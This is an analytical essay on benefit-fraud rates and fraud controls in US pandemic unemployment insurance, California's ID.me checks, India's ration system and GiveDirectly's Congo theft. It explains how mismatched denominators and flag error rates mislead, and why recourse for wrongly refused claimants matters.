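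In August 2023 the Labor Department estimated that 35.9 per cent of PUA benefits were improper payments. An improper payment is any payment that a programme should not have made or made in the wrong amount, whether or not anyone cheated. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General breaks the rate down into three parts:

| Part of the rate | Share of PUA benefits |
|---|---|
| Overpaid | 17.0% |
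| Underpaid | 1.5% |
| Impossible to classify | 17.4% |

Underpayments were losses to claimants. The unclassified payments lacked the evidence an auditor would need to judge them. Some were probably fraudulent, and others went to entitled people whose state had failed to collect or keep their papers. The share of benefits overpaid could therefore be anywhere from 17.0 to 34.4 per cent, and only part of that is fraud. The department wrote that the rate "should not be considered a fraud estimate".

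Honest mistakes, such as a claimant misreading a form or an official miscalculating a benefit, can account for a lot of money. The Department of Labor's *Improper Payments Historical Information* says that most improper payments in the permanent unemployment programmes do not result from fraud. That may not have been true of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which attracted organised criminals.

AEI's *Labor Department Report Finds Pandemic Unemployment Program Had a Staggering 36 Percent* (2023), a blog post from a conservative think tank, applies the 36 per cent rate to the 15.2 million apparent recipients in August 2020 and concludes that 5.4 million people "were paid improperly". That number includes about 2.6 million people whose payments nobody could classify, and it assumes that a share of payments is also a share of people. AEI has better support for its argument that the rate was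 above average at the start. An earlier inspector general's report on four states found a combined improper payment rate of 42 per cent for PUA and the weekly supplement in their first six months, though neither the 36 nor the 42 per cent is a fraud rate.

### Why the money was easy to take

Under the regular programme, staff review a claim and can ask the former employer whether the person lost a job, but most PUA applicants had no employer to ask. For the first nine months, the law let them certify their own work history and eligibility, and the state could then approve the claim. A state could not refuse someone PUA just because they had been disqualified from the regular programme, for example for misconduct.

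The payments were large enough to attract professional criminals. GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*, a 2024 review of the states' safeguards, gives an average benefit of $232 a week. With the $600 supplement, a false claim could bring in $832 a week, and a thief could backdate it to collect several weeks at once. Someone with a list of stolen identities could file hundreds of claims, and AI agents could now do the filing.

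States also had little time. Labor Department officials said that a benefit programme normally takes 30 to 48 months to set up, but most states were paying PUA claims within about two months. New unemployment claims of all kinds had risen tenfold in two to three weeks. States moved staff from looking for overpayments to processing claims.

GAO asked states which safeguards they had used in PUA, and 47 states and the District of Columbia answered:

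| Safeguard | In use by April 2020 | At its peak |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a government-issued ID | 35% | 85% |
| Paying an outside company to verify identity | 19% | 79% |
| Checking Social Security numbers | 52% | 75% |
| Checking the internet address of the applicant | 48% | 88% |
| Looking for suspicious patterns across claims | 44% | 92% |

These figures probably overstate the states' safeguards, because a state could count a safeguard that it applied to only some claims. Some states checked new applicants but not people they had already approved, so a thief approved early could keep collecting. Simple comparisons between claims would have caught some of the theft. For example, one email address in GAO's sample appeared on more than 2,000 other payments.

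Checking a Social Security number does little to stop a thief who has stolen a real one along with the matching name and date of birth. The check can confirm that the person exists, but identity proofing has to establish that the applicant is that person. State officials told the inspector general's auditors that fraudsters had passed the check with stolen identities.

The inspector general's office also searched claims for three warning signs: a suspicious email address, a Social Security number used in several states, and a dead person's Social Security number. It found at least one in 10.8 per cent of PUA claims, against 0.8 per cent of claims in a programme that gave extra weeks to people who had used up their regular benefits. Claimants in the second programme had documented work histories, which suggests that self-certification made a large difference. But they had also been through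 the regular programme's other checks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of self-certification. No one had investigated the flagged claims either, and some may have come from honest people who had moved between states.

The inspector general had warned about self-certification in April 2020, within a month of the law's passage. The Labor Department replied that Congress had written the rule and only Congress could change it. Congress changed it in December to require identity checks and proof of past work. By the end of that month, people had filed 81 per cent of the PUA claims that states would eventually approve.

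A stricter programme would also have taken longer to pay honest applicants. The Labor Department credits PUA with keeping 5 million Americans out of poverty, and many self-employed workers would have struggled to produce documents in the spring of 2020. But some of the missing safeguards, such as checking whether hundreds of claims used the same bank account, would have required no extra work from applicants.

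### California's suspected fraud

California suspected $20 billion in unemployment fraud during the pandemic. The California Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, reports that $18.7 billion (94 per cent) was in the temporary federal programmes and $1.3 billion in the state's own.

The federal programmes' 94 per cent share of suspected fraud partly reflects how much more money they paid out. They paid $146 billion in California, or 81 per cent of benefits, while the state programme paid about $35 billion. But the rate of suspected fraud was also about three and a half times as high in the federal programmes, at nearly 13 per cent of benefits compared with 3.7 per cent in the state programme.

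But the state's rate is probably too high. Its Employment Development Department asked claimants to confirm their identity and counted those who did not as fraudsters. The Legislative Analyst's Office points out that many had already used up their benefits and had no reason to reply. Others may have tried to send documents, failed, and given up. The office suggests that fraud may have totalled only $100 million, based on the work of a team that the governor's administration had set up. If that is right, more than 90 per cent of the suspected fraud in the state programme was not fraud, and the true rate was about 0.3 per cent.

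Suppose a department writes to 10,000 claimants, of whom 100 are impostors, and counts everyone who does not reply as fraudulent. None of the impostors replies, and neither do 12 per cent of the 9,900 genuine claimants. The department would count 1,288 people as fraudulent, although 1,188 of them are genuine, and report a fraud rate of 13 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent. If 2,000 of the 10,000 were impostors, the same rule would flag 2,960 people, and about two-thirds of them would be impostors. Failure to reply is therefore much stronger evidence of fraud in a programme where impostors are common than in one where they are rare.

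The Legislative Analyst's Office makes this criticism only of the state figure. If the department treated silence the same way in federal claims, the $18.7 billion figure is also too high, though probably by a smaller proportion. When a state freezes claims on this kind of evidence, as California did, it wrongly cuts off income to genuine claimants.

### Missing grain and disputed savings in India

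In *Understanding Leakages in the Public Distribution System* (2015), Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera estimated that about 42 per cent of India's subsidised grain failed to reach households in 2011–12. They compared the amount the government released with the amount households in a national survey reported buying. This method can't identify who took the missing grain or where. Some of it may have been taken before it reached a shop, and a fingerprint scanner at the shop could not have prevented that. If families forgot to report some of their purchases, the true loss was smaller.

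Ghost beneficiaries can explain only a small part of these losses. Even if thieves had drawn a full ration on every fake card in the Jharkhand study, ghosts would account for at most about 3 of the 20 percentage points of leakage there in early 2017. The obvious explanation for the rest is that dealers gave real customers too little or nothing.

Most of the ration cards that Jharkhand cancelled belonged to real households. But the Indian government's accounts treat cancelled cards as fake or duplicate, and count the food they would have drawn as savings from Aadhaar. If the real households were entitled to average rations, about 88 of every 100 rupees that the state saved by cancelling cards came from taking away their rations.

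Drèze and Khera also challenged the World Bank's widely repeated claim, in its *World Development Report 2016*, that Aadhaar could save India $11 billion a year. They traced the figure to a source that gave $11 billion as the total value of certain welfare payments. To save that much, the government would have had to stop those payments altogether.

The cooking gas subsidy bill for April to December 2015, after the government had begun paying the subsidy into bank accounts, was about 233 billion rupees lower than in the same months of 2014. The national auditor attributed some 216 billion of the fall to cheaper oil and only 18 billion to people buying fewer subsidised cylinders. Fraud prevention accounts for at most that 18 billion, since some families may have bought less for other reasons.

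Aadhaar may still have saved some money, but a credible estimate would require a household survey like the one used in the Jharkhand experiment, not just a count of cancelled cards.

### Staff who kept the SIM cards

Sending money directly to people's phones bypasses the ration dealer, but someone still has to give each recipient the right SIM card. GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023) describes how the charity's own staff exploited this step in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

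Recipients normally register their SIM cards with an independent mobile-money agent. In South Kivu, a remote and violent province, the nearest agent was often far away, so GiveDirectly let its enrolment staff register the cards to spare people a dangerous journey. Some staff registered SIM cards in recipients' names, kept those cards, and put different ones in the recipients' phones. When payments began in late August 2022, the money went to accounts in recipients' names that the thieves controlled. Outside accomplices, including mobile-money agents, helped transfer the money onward.

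GiveDirectly had checks that should have exposed this, including visits by a separate audit team and calls to recipients. The conspirators recruited people in both the audit and calling teams and suppressed complaints from families who had received nothing. They also chose the most remote villages, where they expected few people to complain. In January 2023, newly hired auditors found signs of a similar scheme in another province before payments there had begun, and GiveDirectly then stopped the payments in South Kivu.

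The charity first put the theft at about $900,000 and later at just under $1.2 million across its Congolese operations in 2022. It describes the larger sum as 0.8 per cent of the $144 million it delivered worldwide that year. That percentage is a fair measure of the organisation's loss, but it understates the risk in the programme. Devex's *GiveDirectly reveals DRC staff stole $900k in mobile cash fraud scheme* compares the first estimate with the $7 million planned for South Kivu over two years, of which it is 13 per cent. About 1,900 of the 5,191 families in the programme, or 37 per cent, lost their first five months of payments.

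By late 2023 GiveDirectly had recovered $11,500, about 1 per cent of the money. It restarted payments in February 2024, one village at a time, and by September it was repaying the families from its own funds. It now requires extra controls when staff register SIM cards.

A fingerprint check at the cash-out point might have made the scheme harder. But some of the agents who would have run the check were part of the scheme, and staff who could register someone else's SIM card might also have enrolled their own fingerprints. GiveDirectly had stopped involving an independent person at registration, which removed one safeguard. The safeguard that eventually worked was an auditor who had not yet joined the conspiracy.

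### Duplicate names on the Philippines' relief lists

A duplicate on a list may be attempted fraud, a clerical error or two people with the same name. In April 2026 the Philippine government was paying 5,000 pesos each to ride-hailing, motorcycle-taxi and delivery drivers, using names supplied by the companies they worked through. Manila Bulletin's *₱2.7-B in cash assistance for drivers in crisis could have been lost* (2026) reports that officials found more than 385,000 duplicates, along with inactive drivers and people working abroad.

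The welfare secretary, Rex Gatchalian, said that about 2.7 billion pesos might have gone to "ghost riders, ghost drivers, duplicates" if the government had sent the money to electronic wallets. The 385,000 duplicates, at 5,000 pesos each, account for about 1.9 billion of this, so the rest must come from other doubtful entries. No one has shown that the companies or drivers meant to steal the money. A driver who works through two apps could easily appear on two lists. Some entries with the same name had different birth dates, so they may have been different people.

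The government chose to pay in person instead, and checked driving licences at the payout sites. Almost 20 per cent of the people listed did not claim the money. Gatchalian attributed this to duplicates, inactive drivers and people abroad, but the number also includes any genuine driver who could not get to a site or gave up in the queue. Some drivers arrived at 2 a.m. for payments that began at 7 a.m.

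### The rates and their denominators

The rates below cannot be ranked against one another because they measure different things as shares of different totals. The rates for California, South Kivu and confirmed PUA fraud are calculated from the published amounts.

| Rate | What it counts | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 11–15% | Fraud, as GAO estimates it | All US unemployment benefits, April 2020 to May 2023 |
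| 35.9% | Overpayments, underpayments and payments impossible to classify | PUA benefits |
| 15.3% | Overpayments that states had confirmed by March 2023 | PUA benefits |
| 0.7% | Fraud that states had confirmed by March 2023 | PUA benefits |
| 10.8% | Claims with a warning sign, not investigated | PUA claims that states submitted for testing |
| 13% | Suspected fraud | Federal unemployment benefits paid in California |
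| 3.7%, or perhaps 0.3% | Suspected fraud, with and without people who did not reply | California's own unemployment benefits |
| 42% | Grain that did not reach households | Subsidised grain released in India, 2011–12 |
| At most 3% | Fake ration cards | Ration cards in the Jharkhand study, early 2017 |
| 0.8% | Money stolen in the Democratic Republic of Congo | GiveDirectly's payments worldwide in 2022 |
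| 13% | Money stolen, by the first estimate | GiveDirectly's planned two-year spending in South Kivu |
| 37% | Families whose first five months of payments went to thieves | Families in the South Kivu programme |

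## Fraud controls that stop legitimate claims

During the pandemic, California's Employment Development Department paid billions of dollars to suspected impostors and cut off hundreds of thousands of legitimate claimants. Both problems came partly from the way it checked identity. Enough data is available to estimate how often it wrongly suspected claimants.

### The backlog of 2020

The department's computers compared each new claim with Social Security and driving-licence records and sent any mismatch to staff. A claim could fail over a small difference, such as when a claimant gave a middle initial but their Social Security record showed no middle name. The department then wrote to the claimant for documents and held payments until staff had processed them.

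In July 2020 the governor appointed a "strike team", led by Richardson and Pahlka, to find out why payments were so late. *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations* (Richardson and Pahlka, 2020) reports that an experienced employee could process 24 claims a day by hand, and that the whole department never managed more than 2,400. In the week ending 22 August, about 60,000 new online claims arrived each day, and the computers sent 40 per cent of them, about 24,000, to staff. This was ten times what staff could handle, and most of these claims needed an identity check.

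By late September the backlog had reached 1.6 million claims. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overseeing Improvements at the Employment Development Department During COVID-19* (2020), about 600,000 were unprocessed applications and a million were claims on which payments had been interrupted. But the California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department* (2021) found that, of the 685,700 claims still in the backlog that December, fewer than 20,000 were unpaid because of unfinished work by the department. About half of the backlogged claims were waiting for claimants to certify that they were still eligible.

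Staff doing the manual reviews identified only 804 impostors among 183,167 cases between May and July 2020, or 0.44 per cent. The strike team misprinted this rate as 0.04 per cent in its report. It then halved the figure, because the appeals board had overturned about half of the identity decisions it reviewed, and concluded that only 0.02 per cent of the cases were likely fraud. With the correct figure, the result is about 0.2 per cent, or one case in 500, the rate the Legislative Analyst's Office gives.

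*Why California's COVID unemployment mess isn't over yet*, by Hepler, repeats the mistake by applying the 0.02 per cent to 1.3 million flagged cases. That would mean fewer than 300 impostors, but staff had already identified 804 in a much smaller group. The 1.3 million are the claims the department sent for manual processing that summer, and the strike team did not have results for all of them.

Even 0.2 per cent is probably too low an estimate of fraud. Halving the figure assumes that people who did not appeal were as likely to be genuine as those who did, but an impostor has little reason to appeal. Staff may also have left impostors who ignored their letters out of the 804. The strike team's criticism of the reviews does not depend on the exact rate, because a thief with a stolen name and Social Security number could still pass the automatic check that stopped honest people with untidy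 records.

Richardson and Pahlka recommended switching off the least useful flags, such as the one for middle initials, until a better check was ready. The department delayed because it feared more fraud, and when applications rose again in late August, it sent hundreds of thousands of extra claims to manual review.

### What ID.me changed

On 19 September the department stopped taking new claims for two weeks to work through old ones and install a check run by ID.me, a private identity-verification company. Route Fifty's *California installs for unemployment identity verification* (2020) describes the procedure. Applicants uploaded a selfie and a picture of a document such as a passport or driving licence, and software checked the data against several sources. If that failed, they could try again in a video call with ID.me staff.

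Critics soon compared two percentages that measure different things. *1.57 million claims unresolved*, a report on a legislative hearing on 7 October, states that ID.me was supposed to verify 91 per cent of claims automatically but had verified only 64 per cent of applicants. The 91 per cent was the strike team's forecast of the share of all claims that would go through without staff work, while the 64 per cent was the share of people who passed one identity check in its first days. The department roughly met the forecast by November, when the California State Auditor found that slightly more than 90 per cent of online claims were processed automatically, up from about 57 per cent.

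But that measure leaves out people whom ID.me could not verify, because they had to apply by phone or on paper and so no longer counted as online claimants. In the first eight weeks there were just under 144,000 of them, about 20 per cent of the applicants the company believed to be legitimate. If about 80 per cent of genuine applicants got past ID.me, and about 90 per cent of those had their claims processed automatically, the success rate for genuine applicants was closer to 72 per cent than to 90. It would be lower still if the company had mistaken some genuine people for fraudsters, because the 144,000 excludes everyone it suspected.

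The fallback, a video call, was also slow. Harvin reports in *California Extends Deadline for Unemployment Applicants to Verify Identity* that by January claimants were waiting hours for one. A workers' rights centre in Sacramento had begun helping people file on paper to avoid ID.me.

### The New Year suspension

The department had already ordered one mass freeze in late September 2020, when it told Bank of America, which issued its unemployment benefit debit cards, to freeze 344,000 accounts. The California State Auditor's companion audit on fraud prevention, also titled *Employment Development Department* (2021), reports that genuine claimants complained they could not pay their bills, and that within about ten days the department asked the bank to release all the accounts. The bank refused to release any account until the department had verified its holder. A consultant rated 72,000 of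 the accounts as low risk, but by 10 December the department had verified only about 7,500 people.

That month, a contractor screened all 9.7 million claims filed since the start of the pandemic for signs of fraud. Around New Year, the department suspended 1.4 million of them without warning the claimants. It began sending instructions on 6 January, in batches to avoid crashing its systems. It first gave people 10 days to prove their identity, then extended this to 30.

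Some accounts say this suspension affected 1.4 million people, and others say 1.1 million. The larger figure covers everyone suspended. In its reply to the auditor, the Employment Development Department (2021) says it asked more than 1.2 million people to verify their identity and more than 150,000 to prove that they met other eligibility requirements. ABC10's *EDD details efforts to get people paid faster* reports that the department sent 1.1 million people through ID.me, and most later accounts of the results cover only this group. None of these sources explains what happened to the other roughly 100,000 people asked to verify their identity.

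ABC10 also reports where the 1.1 million stood in mid-February 2021:

| Result by mid-February | People |
|---|---|
| Cleared by ID.me | 409,000 |
| Failed or gave up | 71,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud, by ID.me's criteria | 67,000 |
| Only just started | 10,000 |
| Not started | About 540,000 |

### How many of the flags were wrong

The California Legislative Analyst's Office later reported that 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims were legitimate. At least 55 per cent of the flags in this group were therefore wrong, assuming no impostors passed ID.me. The legitimate claimants had gone several weeks without money. Dividing by 1.4 million instead gives 43 per cent, but that counts everyone outside the ID.me group as a fraudster, and nobody has published results for those people.

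The 55 per cent is a minimum because it assumes that the other 500,000 people were all impostors. That assumption is unsafe, because if the department had treated everyone who had not passed by February as fraudulent, it would have been wrong about nearly 200,000 people who later proved their identity.

Many people may not have known they had to reply. About 454,000 had never opened the department's email. The strike team had also found 7,695 pending cases in which an address was too long for the database, so any letter would have come back undelivered. Each field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail. Legislators' staff described constituents who had sent their documents several times without getting an acknowledgement. During the pandemic the department disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, mostly because identity documents had not arrived or staff had not processed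 them in time. The appeals board reversed most of the decisions that reached it.

Some of the claimants who did not reply were certainly impostors too. About 6 per cent of the flags were correct if the 67,000 cases that ID.me suspected were all fraud and nobody else was an impostor, and 45 per cent were correct if everyone who never passed the identity check was an impostor. The true share is between these figures, and the department could have narrowed the range by investigating a random sample of the people who did not reply.

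The September freeze has the same problem. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency (2021) told a legislator that by February 2021, only about 16,000 of the holders of some 350,000 frozen cards had confirmed their identity. It described the other 334,000 as suspected fraud. Many probably were fraudulent, since these accounts had shown several warning signs, such as large numbers of claims from one address. But they presumably included many of the 72,000 accounts that the consultant had rated as low risk.

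### The same filter in normal times and in a crisis

A fraud filter can classify 95 per cent of claims correctly even when most of the claims it flags are legitimate. Suppose a department receives 1 million claims and uses a filter that catches 95 per cent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of legitimate ones. The table shows the results when 1 per cent of claims are fraudulent, as in a fairly normal year, and when 15 per cent are, as in a crisis.

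| | 1% fraud | 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 10,000 | 150,000 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 9,500 | 142,500 |
| Honest claims flagged | 49,500 | 42,500 |
| All flagged claims | 59,000 | 185,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 77% |

In general, if b is the share of claims that are fraudulent, s the share of frauds the filter catches, and f the share of honest claims it wrongly flags, then:

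Share of flags that are right = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

The filter stops a similar number of honest people in normal times and in the crisis, but it catches far more frauds in the crisis. It catches about one fraud for every five honest people it stops in normal times, compared with more than three for every honest person it stops in the crisis. An automatic suspension that seems reasonable during a wave of fraud can therefore do far more harm than good after the wave has passed, even if the software hasn't changed.

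Checking flagged claims a second time before stopping payment can greatly reduce the number of honest claims stopped. If the department ran a second filter with the same error rates on the 59,000 claims flagged in the normal year, and its errors were unrelated to the first filter's, 9,025 frauds and 2,475 honest claims would remain flagged. About 78 per cent of the flags would then be right, but another 475 frauds would be missed. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because two filters that use the same faulty address or misspelt name tend to make the same mistake.

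California had both levels of fraud at once. The Employment Development Department's *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Activities* (2021) identifies 0.74 per cent of regular unemployment benefits as fraud, and 24.42 per cent of benefits in PUA, the emergency programme. At those rates, 12 per cent of the claims flagged by the invented filter would be fraudulent in the regular programme and 86 per cent in the emergency one. The comparison is rough because the department's percentages are shares of money, not of claims. It still suggests that a flag on a regular claim should have led to a phone call or a letter, even if the same flag on an emergency claim justified stopping payment.

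The real screening flagged 600,000 legitimate claims, about 6 per cent of the 9.7 million on file, which is close to the error rate in the invented example. Yet most of its flags in the ID.me group were wrong, despite the high level of fraud. This is probably because earlier checks had already removed many of the obvious cases, and when less fraud remains, a larger share of the people a new filter flags are honest. CBS News reports that the department considered 3.5 million claims potentially fraudulent and had disqualified nearly 2 million of them before it suspended the other 1.4 million.

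### Who fails a remote identity check

A remote identity check requires an accepted document, a working camera, an internet connection and matching records. Many claimants lacked at least one of these or could not use them easily. Richardson and Pahlka found that the department's claims website did not work on mobile phones, and that people who were not fluent in English had almost no help. Later, most suspended claimants who passed ID.me had their claims released within two or three days. People whose name or date of birth differed from the one on their claim, perhaps because of a marriage or a typing error, had to wait seven to ten days for a manual review.

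Blind people face a more basic problem, because most of these checks require them to aim a camera. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, studied how blind and low-vision people in the United States prove their identity to government services, mainly Social Security. They collected 1,091 Reddit posts, sorted the 219 relevant ones by theme, and interviewed 16 blind or low-vision people, 11 of them totally blind, for about an hour each.

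One participant lost access to a Social Security account because automatic checks rejected every photograph of the person's ID and gave no error message that a screen reader could read aloud. Another had learned to steady the camera at elbow height when photographing his card, then run the picture through text-recognition software to check that he had captured the correct side. One woman had to leave the login page to find her security code in her email, and by the time she returned, the page had reset and sent her a new one.

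The design of the check mattered more than the type of biometric. One participant could use Apple's Face ID without help because it guided him with sound and vibration, but he found ID.me much less accessible because its face check relied on visual cues. Several people preferred fingerprints, which they could give by touch. In India, however, fingerprint scanners exclude many old people and manual workers, so neither method suits everyone. Another participant had proved their identity to a company by holding up documents on a video call while a trained employee gave directions, but could not find this option at Social Security.

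These failures can also make fraud easier. At a Social Security office, a participant who could not see the screen had to bring a friend and say her Social Security number aloud in the waiting area. Others gave helpers access to their accounts. Some relied on the telephone, which voice cloning is making less secure.

The study is good evidence of how these checks go wrong, but it cannot show how often. It recruited participants from mailing lists and had no comparison group of sighted people. The paper also gives the number of interviews as 13 in some places, including the table that reports how many participants had each problem. The Reddit searches used general terms such as "social security fraud", and some of the quoted posts describe problems a sighted person could have had just as easily.

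Neither this study nor the state auditor's figures can show whether remote checks fail more often for older people, people with darker skin or people on low incomes. The auditor's 20 per cent failure rate is an average for all applicants believed to be legitimate. To measure any differences, a tester would have to recruit people whose identities were already confirmed, have them use the same software on their own phones, and compare rejection rates between groups.

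### What the controls blocked, and what delay would have cost

California had good reason to tighten its checks. The California State Auditor found that the state's Employment Development Department had stopped 1.6 million claims before paying anything on them because it could not confirm the claimants' identities. The auditor estimated that this withheld $12.8 billion. The department had paid another $10.4 billion on about 597,000 claims before finding that it could not confirm those claimants' identities. Both sums are uncertain because they include claims from genuine people who never replied to requests to verify their identity. The department's estimates of the fraud it prevented have ranged from $7 billion to "up to $60 billion".

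Some of the fraud was blatant, with more than 1,700 claims coming from a single address. The department estimated that it had paid $810 million to about 45,000 claimants whose details matched those of people in prison or jail. By 2016, 35 states were comparing unemployment claims with state prison records, but California was not.

In September 2020 the department also stopped automatically backdating claims under the emergency programme and made people request back payments separately. New claims then fell considerably. The auditor could not prove that the change caused the drop, but large back payments were one of the main attractions for thieves, and genuine applicants could still get them by filling in another form.

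A mistake by the department gives the best evidence of what happens without a hold on suspicious claims. From April to August 2020, it removed one of its stops on payments to people with unconfirmed identities, believing that other safeguards would catch them. It paid more than $1 billion on almost 77,000 claims that it never managed to confirm, and $490 million on 93,000 claims that it later confirmed. So 55 per cent of these claims were genuine, but about two-thirds of the money went to the unconfirmed ones, which averaged about $13,000 each, compared with $5,300 for the confirmed ones.

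Most of the unconfirmed claims received money only for past weeks. One claimant, whose identity the department never confirmed, collected almost $22,000 for the 26 weeks before the claim. A narrower control might therefore have prevented much of the loss with less harm to honest people. The department could have paid current benefits each week and held back the lump sum for past weeks until it had checked the claimant's identity.

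The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021) suggests that before suspending payments at New Year 2021, the department could have warned people and given them three weeks to verify their identity. The department's own calculations used an average benefit of $282 a week, and a new federal supplement added $300. If all 500,000 people who never passed ID.me were impostors still drawing benefits, three more weeks of payments would have cost roughly $870 million. The real cost would have been lower, because some of these people were genuine and many claims had already run out.

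At the same rates, the 600,000 genuine claimants went without about $1 billion in total over three weeks. They could recover the money once the department confirmed their identity, but many had to pay for rent and food in the meantime. A three-week warning would have cost at most about a twelfth of the $10.4 billion the department had already paid on claims it could not confirm. As the auditor pointed out, the department could have saved more by screening claims earlier. It did not order the December review until about eight months into the pandemic, four months after it noticed fraudulent claims rising.

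## Getting a wrong decision reversed

California could have spared many honest claimants by warning them before it suspended their payments. A warning is one part of recourse, which means every route by which a person can get a wrong refusal, suspension or deletion corrected. The other parts matter at the counter, during a dispute or after it:

| Part of recourse | What the person gets | What happens without it |
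|---|---|---|
| Notice | A warning, with time to reply, before payment stops | They find out when no money arrives |
| Stated reason | The fact or rule behind the decision | They don't know what to correct, or where |
| Fallback at the counter | Another way to prove identity that day | They go home with nothing |
| Someone who can decide | A member of staff with the power to fix the mistake | Staff can only repeat what the computer shows |
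| Payment during the dispute | An income until the decision is final | They may win after losing their home |
| Appeal | A new decision by somebody independent | The office that made the mistake judges it |
| Back pay | The money they should have had | The agency keeps what it wrongly withheld |

A gap in one part of the appeals process can make the other parts useless. For example, a good appeals board cannot help a pensioner who never learns that an official has removed her from the beneficiary list.

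### Notice, reasons and someone who can decide

During the pandemic, fewer than 1 per cent of people who called California's call centres about a claim reached a member of staff, and few of those got their problem resolved, the state's Legislative Analyst's Office reports. Even fluent English speakers struggled to understand letters from the Employment Development Department. Before an appeal, the department also gives claimants its internal report on their case, which the office calls incomprehensible.

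A clear reason for a refusal lets the claimant see whether the department has the facts or the rules wrong. The office reviewed one case in which the department refused a worker because forecasters expected employment in that occupation to fall by 0.9 per cent. In another, it refused a woman because she was looking after her children while unemployed. Neither is a valid ground under the state's rules, which let parents care for their children as long as they arrange childcare once they are hired. Both workers could have won by pointing to the rule, but sending more documents would not have helped them.

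Recording reasons can also help an agency find its own mistakes. California's department noticed that its computers were sending many claims to staff for review because applicants had written the day before the month in their date of birth, as people do in much of the world. It made the online form clearer, and these delays became less common without anyone having to appeal.

A 2021 state law requires the department to tell people how to correct an error before disqualifying them for it. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggests also setting a minimum time to reply and requiring the department to try calling, texting or emailing people before cutting them off. Letters alone are unreliable because some addresses are too long for the department's database.

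### A fallback at the counter in Andhra Pradesh

When a fingerprint check fails, a fallback at the counter helps more than an appeal because the person can still collect that day. The only fallback at Jharkhand's ration shops was a code sent to a phone. Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, had earlier let people without a working biometric record collect wages and pensions in the old way, by showing their papers.

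In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) studied the state's Smartcards, which carried a photograph and usually a chip holding the owner's fingerprints and account details. The owner put the card into a machine and scanned a finger the machine chose at random. If the scan matched the print on the card, the owner got cash and a printed receipt, and some machines also announced the payment aloud in Telugu, the local language.

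The cards served the rural work scheme and a pension scheme for old people, widows and disabled people. The state also changed who handed out the money. Workers had travelled to a post office, while pensioners had collected from a village official. Under the new system, banks and their contractors hired local women, preferably with no family ties to village officials, to pay people in their own villages.

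The researchers randomised the order in which 157 sub-districts, covering about 19 million people, received the system. The 112 treated sub-districts began more than two years before the 45 in the control group. In 2012 the researchers surveyed about 8,100 households and compared what people said they had received with what the government had paid out in their names.

The state introduced the cards gradually. A village could switch only when at least 40 per cent of a programme's beneficiaries there had cards. After the switch, the new cash agents paid everyone, including people without cards, who acknowledged their payment on a paper list. Some cardholders also got paid without a successful check, for example when the machine broke down or their fingerprints did not match. After two years, only about half of the payments in the treated areas went to people with cards.

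| Result in treated areas | Rural work scheme | Pensions |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collect a payment | 22 minutes less, from 112 | No clear change |
| Wait between work and payment | 6 to 10 days less, from 34 | Not measured |
| Money received | 24% more | 5% more |
| Leakage | 18%, against 31% in control areas | Down by 2.8 percentage points, or almost half |
| Access | 49% of households got work, against 42% | No change |
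| Users who preferred the new system | 90% | 93% |

The government spent no more on either programme, so the extra money came from officials who had been keeping it. The leakage rate for the work scheme is less certain than the other results. The researchers had to adjust the official records because there were almost twice as many job cards as households holding them. Chance alone would also produce a difference this large about one time in nine. The 24 per cent increase in earnings does not depend on that adjustment.

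The researchers also looked for harm to the worst-off people and found none. For example, the longest waits in treated areas were no longer than those in control areas. The approval figures are weaker evidence, because only people who had at least enrolled for a card were asked the question. People who never managed to enrol might have answered differently.

The experiment tested the whole package, so it cannot prove that manual payments caused the good results. In treated areas, people in villages that had switched saved 33 minutes per collection whether or not they had cards, but leakage fell only among cardholders. This suggests that the local pay points saved time and the fingerprint check reduced theft, although people who got cards may have differed from those who did not. Either way, manual payments served their main purpose of keeping people without cards from losing out when their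 village switched.

### Do overrides let fraud back in?

A manual override, a rule that lets staff pay someone whose electronic check has failed, can also enable theft. An official who has invented a worker cannot enrol that worker's fingerprints, but may keep collecting the wages through the override. In the Smartcard study, Muralidharan and colleagues reasoned that if most recipients without cards are invented, the cards may save little money until the state stops paying anyone who lacks one.

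The results partly support this. About 11 per cent of the sampled households in the work scheme were ghosts, and the cards did not clearly change that share. The researchers expected this, because the state had decided to keep making payments without a biometric check and never removed the ghosts from its lists.

But leakage in the scheme still fell by about two-fifths, mainly because officials less often claimed wages in the names of real people who had received neither work nor pay. In control areas, 26 per cent of the job cards with recorded wages belonged to real households that said they had received nothing. That share was about 8 percentage points lower in treated areas. Once a real worker had a card, officials could no longer easily collect wages without the worker's knowledge, and many seem to have responded by giving such workers work. The override had drawbacks, but the state did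 not have to abolish it to reduce theft.

The amount of grain lost to false overrides depends on who can use the override and whether anyone checks. Suppose a ration shop serves 400 households and 2.5 per cent of their cards fail authentication, the rate Singh and Chhatre found in Andhra Pradesh in 2017. The dealer would need ten overrides a month. If nine of the ten families are genuine, a ban on overrides stops one theft and sends nine families home without food. Even if all ten claims were false, the dealer would gain only 2.5 per cent of the shop's grain.

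A dealer with unlimited overrides might record 80 of them and sell the grain. A state that counts overrides would notice, since similar shops report about ten, and could ask some of the 80 families what they received. It should also check any shop that reports none, because the dealer may be turning people away.

India's Social Justice Ministry has adopted part of this approach for one group of school scholarships. Under rules it issued in October 2026, officials must keep a record of pupils who prove their identity in another way and audit those cases from time to time, according to Patrika's *Aadhaar Authentication Rules* (2026).

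### Appeals in California

Californians who are denied unemployment benefits can appeal to an administrative law judge, who works for a separate appeals board and hears both sides. The California Legislative Analyst's Office found that between 2019 and 2021, judges overturned more than half of the decisions that workers appealed. In the rest of the country, the share was less than a quarter.

California's department may have refused more eligible people than other states did, or the state's judges may have been more willing to overrule it. Judges in California overturned 32 per cent of the decisions that employers appealed, compared with 35 per cent elsewhere. This is some evidence against the second explanation, because the judges were not more willing to overrule the department in general, but they could still have been more sympathetic to workers.

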